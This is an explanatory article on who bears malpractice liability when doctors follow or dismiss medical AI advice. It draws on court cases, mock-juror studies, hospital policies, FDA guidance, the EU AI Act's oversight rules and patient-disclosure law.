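*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) compares malpractice law in the United States and Germany. In both countries, the patient has to show that the doctor owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused the injury. An American jury usually decides after hearing experts hired by each side. German judges appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive.

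A doctor who follows a wrong prediction isn't negligent just because it was wrong. If software misses a clot that most radiologists would also have missed, a doctor who accepts its result may have met the standard of care, but the software's all-clear is a poor excuse if the clot was obvious. A radiologist who examines a flagged spot and finds a plausible harmless cause may have acted reasonably even if the flag was correct, but one who never looked at the spot probably did not.

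*Doctors, Bots And The Buck* (Phillips, 2026) quotes a paper by Medical Protection, a British body that supports doctors facing claims. Medical Protection warns that a doctor who rejects appropriate AI advice could face allegations of negligence, while one who follows bad advice could become the "liability sink", the obvious target for a claim.

### Few cases to go on

No published judgment seems to address whether a doctor was negligent for following a wrong AI diagnosis or dismissing a correct one. The closest is a wrongful-death case involving a screening tool for heart abnormalities, which reached Alabama's Supreme Court. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That outcome gives little guidance on how to judge the doctor.

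Patients have also sued over the sinus-surgery navigation system that Reuters investigated, though it does not diagnose disease. Asharq Al-Awsat's *عندما يصل الذكاء الاصطناعي الطبي إلى المحكمة... من يتحمل مسؤولية الخطأ؟* ("When medical AI reaches court, who is responsible for the error?") reports that in September 2026 a Texas appeals court rejected a petition from the system's maker about redacted documents. The ruling did not address whether the system had injured anyone.

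Richard Anderson, who runs the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the United States, has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits, according to KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026). One reason may be that patients seldom know what the software found. If it flags a tumour and the clinician dismisses the finding, a patient who never learns of the flag can't sue over the dismissal.

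### What mock jurors decided

Because there have been so few verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published one such study in *NEJM AI* in 2025, and Bettelheim (2026) reported on it in November 2026 in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*.

AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the full results. One group of 652 people read about a missed brain bleed, and another of 682 read about a missed lung cancer. The radiologist missed the disease in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether an AI had found it and whether participants learned how often the AI was wrong. These are the shares who sided with the patient:

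| | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew that 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and jurors knew that 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Radiologists were in a clearly worse position when they dismissed a correct AI flag than when they missed the disease without AI. Agreeing with a wrong all-clear from the AI made little difference, unless participants were also told how rarely its all-clears were wrong.

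According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right. Telling participants that half the flags were false removed the extra blame in the brain-bleed case. In the cancer case, it lowered the share who assigned blame by only 5.6 points, which could be chance. A flag that is right half the time is still a good reason to look again before ruling out a brain bleed, so a high error rate doesn't excuse a careless dismissal.

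*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (*Nature Health*, March 2026), a later study by the same team, tested whether the radiologist's way of working mattered. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old with signs of a stroke. An AI correctly flagged a brain bleed, but the radiologist saw none. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving drug that can worsen bleeding, and suffered irreversible brain damage.

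In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without the AI and then with it, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. For the single reading, 74.7% (106 of 142) found a breach of duty, compared with 52.9% (74 of 140) for the double reading. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the lower figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist without AI.

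The error and the injury were identical, so participants were responding to the procedure. They may have valued the independent first reading, or they may have thought that two readings were more careful than one. The experiment can't separate these explanations because no radiologist in it read the scan twice with the AI's result. Participants in both studies read a short summary online, without lawyers' arguments or discussion with other jurors.

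### Does an expert judge differently from a juror?

Tacconelli and colleagues tested whether doctors, who advise German courts, would judge a colleague differently than the public would. They asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about a woman with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

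The results are easier to compare when grouped by the dose the patient received:

| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American public | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among Americans, the AI's agreement made a difference of 0.42 points whichever dose the doctor gave. The difference was larger, 0.76 points, among German physicians when the dose was nonstandard. Their smaller difference for the standard dose could be due to chance, and so could the German public's difference for the nonstandard dose.

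The American results match those of an earlier experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). In the newer study, rejecting AI advice that matched standard care received the lowest rating in both countries. But every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so a doctor who disagreed with the AI still had a reasonable defence. The newer study covered one treatment decision, not a diagnosis, and its physicians, from four academic hospitals, may not judge as experienced court experts do.

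### When deferring is safer for the doctor

Bernstein worries that doctors will order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. The juror results allow a rough estimate of how strong that incentive is.

Suppose a missed disease does 10 times as much harm to the patient as a needless follow-up test and, without AI, also carries 10 times the legal risk for the doctor. The test is then worthwhile for both if the chance of disease is above 1 in 11, or 9%. In the brain-bleed study, a correct AI flag made participants 1.3 times as likely to side with the patient as they were without AI (72.9 ÷ 56.3). This raises the doctor's legal ratio from 10 to 13 and lowers the doctor's threshold to 1 in 14, or 7%. A doctor who thinks a flag has an 8% chance of being right then has a legal reason to order the test, although the patient would be better off without it.

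That distortion is small by itself, but it grows if a flag on file also makes patients more likely to sue. If they sued three times as often (an invented figure), the ratio would be about 39 and the threshold 2.5%. In the London breast-screening study, about 4% of the flags that readers dismissed were for women who had cancer or later developed it. On these assumptions, dismissing a typical flag from that group would be better for the woman but riskier for the reader.

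*Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a hospital policy in Shenzhen, China, that creates a similar incentive. A clinician who overrides a correct AI recommendation is liable for any resulting harm. If the AI and the clinician are both wrong, the hospital, the developer and independent experts review how to share liability. Clinicians may therefore share the blame for following a wrong recommendation but bear it alone for rejecting a correct one. However, the policy does discourage blind agreement, because clinicians are also liable if they skip a required check.

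The duty to exercise independent judgment works against this incentive. Anderson warns that doctors put themselves at legal risk if they follow AI advice that departs from standard care. Bizcommunity's *Why ChatGPT can’t get you out of a medical malpractice claim* similarly argues, from an insurance perspective, that a doctor who signs off on a wrong AI reading is liable for it and that following the software doesn't by itself meet the standard of care.

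This duty is probably the weaker influence. Half of the mock jurors found against a radiologist who made the same mistake as the AI about the brain bleed, compared with nearly three quarters when the radiologist had dismissed a correct flag. Proving that a doctor deferred to the AI is also difficult. A radiologist who agreed with the software can claim to have read the scan independently, and there may be no record to disprove it.

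On 9 November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' group, adopted a policy of seeking laws to protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its advice, according to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*. Such a law would let doctors act on sound doubts, but without conditions it would also protect a doctor who dismissed an AI flag without looking at the scan. Limiting the protection to doctors who recorded a reason for disagreeing would avoid most of that problem.

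### The hospital and the manufacturer

The public tends to blame the doctor first. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Hospitals don't escape blame, however. In a survey of more than 1,000 endoscopy patients, most held both the hospital and the doctor responsible for an AI device's mistakes, according to Citeline's *Who is Responsible For AI Gone Wrong?*

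How a hospital uses AI also affects how much people blame the hospital. Jungmin Choi, Yeun Joon Kim and colleagues ran two experiments for *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (2026), with about 900 participants, mostly in Britain and the United States. In the first, participants held the hospital most responsible when AI had acted alone (an average rating of 5.80), less when a doctor and AI had worked together (5.10), and least when a doctor had acted alone (4.67). Their willingness to take legal action followed the same order.

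The second experiment compared three ways for doctors and AI to work together. When they worked interactively, the hospital's responsibility rating was 4.87, close to the 4.82 for a doctor alone and well below the 5.59 for AI alone. The other two arrangements were rated 5.38 and 5.68, close to AI alone. The researchers conclude that people react less negatively when the doctor actively engages with the AI instead of simply relying on it. These ratings measure blame and intentions, and a court might still find that the hospital had done nothing wrong.

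Hospitals choose the software, train staff and decide whether staff must use it, so there are good reasons for hospitals to share liability. The AMA argues that a hospital should be responsible if it requires doctors to use a product that then causes harmful errors. In practice, the division of responsibility is often unclear. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, describes a study in which it remained unclear who was responsible for 12 missed lung clots.

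A patient could also sue the manufacturer. Under strict product liability, the patient has to show that a product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Phillips reports that courts in England and Wales have held that software is not a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, so the Act does not normally cover stand-alone AI. The EU's new Product Liability Directive does cover software, but only for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

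Strict liability wouldn't make every wrong prediction grounds for compensation, because a miss within the model's stated error rate doesn't prove a defect. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that when nobody can tell how a model reached its answer, it is harder to establish what caused the error and who was at fault.

### What regulators require

American law exempts some decision software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. This condition only helps determine whether the FDA regulates the product, although developers sometimes describe it as a general requirement for AI to be explainable. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify for the exemption, so clot detectors and mammography systems are regulated devices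 no matter how explainable their results are.

In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance to give more leeway to software that makes a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate. In November, Bettelheim reported that the agency was considering whether AI devices needed a new framework. Neither development determines whether an individual doctor was negligent.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with the doctor's role. *Clinical AI Liability Literacy, Disclosure Confidence, and Adoption Readiness* explains that medical AI may count as high-risk and require human oversight if it needs an outside assessment before sale. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. Article 26 requires organisations that use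 these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

These rules did not yet apply to AI medical devices in December 2026. The original Act set their start date as 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it to as late as 2 August 2028. When the rules do apply, doctors will be guaranteed the power to disregard a prediction, but national liability law will still determine who pays if they are wrong to disregard it.

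### What a patient can expect

Most patients have no clear legal right to know that AI contributed to their diagnosis, but since September 2025 Texas has required practitioners to tell patients when they use AI for diagnosis. *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* (2026), a *Michigan Law Review* note, argues for a wider rule based on the American principle that doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would consider important. It points out that courts already apply this principle when a trainee takes part in treatment or a hospital outsources the reading of a scan. The proposed rule would cover AI that plays a meaningful part in a diagnosis, but would not require a technical explanation or give patients a veto.

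Surveys suggest patients care who makes the decision. In HealthDay's *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (2026), 56% of American patients were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions if their doctor could override it, but only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review.

Some hospitals permanently store the AI's findings with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, but practice varies. MDLinx's *AI and malpractice risk* predicts that malpractice cases will examine whether the doctor considered the AI's output, whether they overrode it, and why. A stored AI finding alone doesn't show why the doctor rejected it. A short note such as "old scar at the marked site, unchanged for three years" would help a careful doctor's defence and give the patient something specific to challenge.

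The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep the AI system logs they control for at least six months. That may be long enough to investigate a missed lung clot, but not a missed breast cancer that is found at the next screening three years later.

Patients can ask another doctor to review the scan, but they have no particular reason to ask if they don't know that their doctor and the software disagreed. Neither the FDA's exemption nor the AI Act requires a hospital to arrange a second review after such a disagreement, though some services do, such as the London screening centres that send disagreements to arbitration.

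A patient who proves that a doctor was careless usually must also show that the carelessness more likely than not caused the injury. Suppose a radiologist carelessly dismisses a correct AI flag for a lung clot and the patient dies. If 30% of such patients die without treatment and 10% with it, treatment would have prevented 20 of every 30 deaths, so the family can probably prove causation. If the clot was mild and the rates are 4% and 3%, treatment would have prevented only one death in four. Some American states allow partial compensation for a lost chance of survival, but elsewhere the family would probably get nothing for the death.
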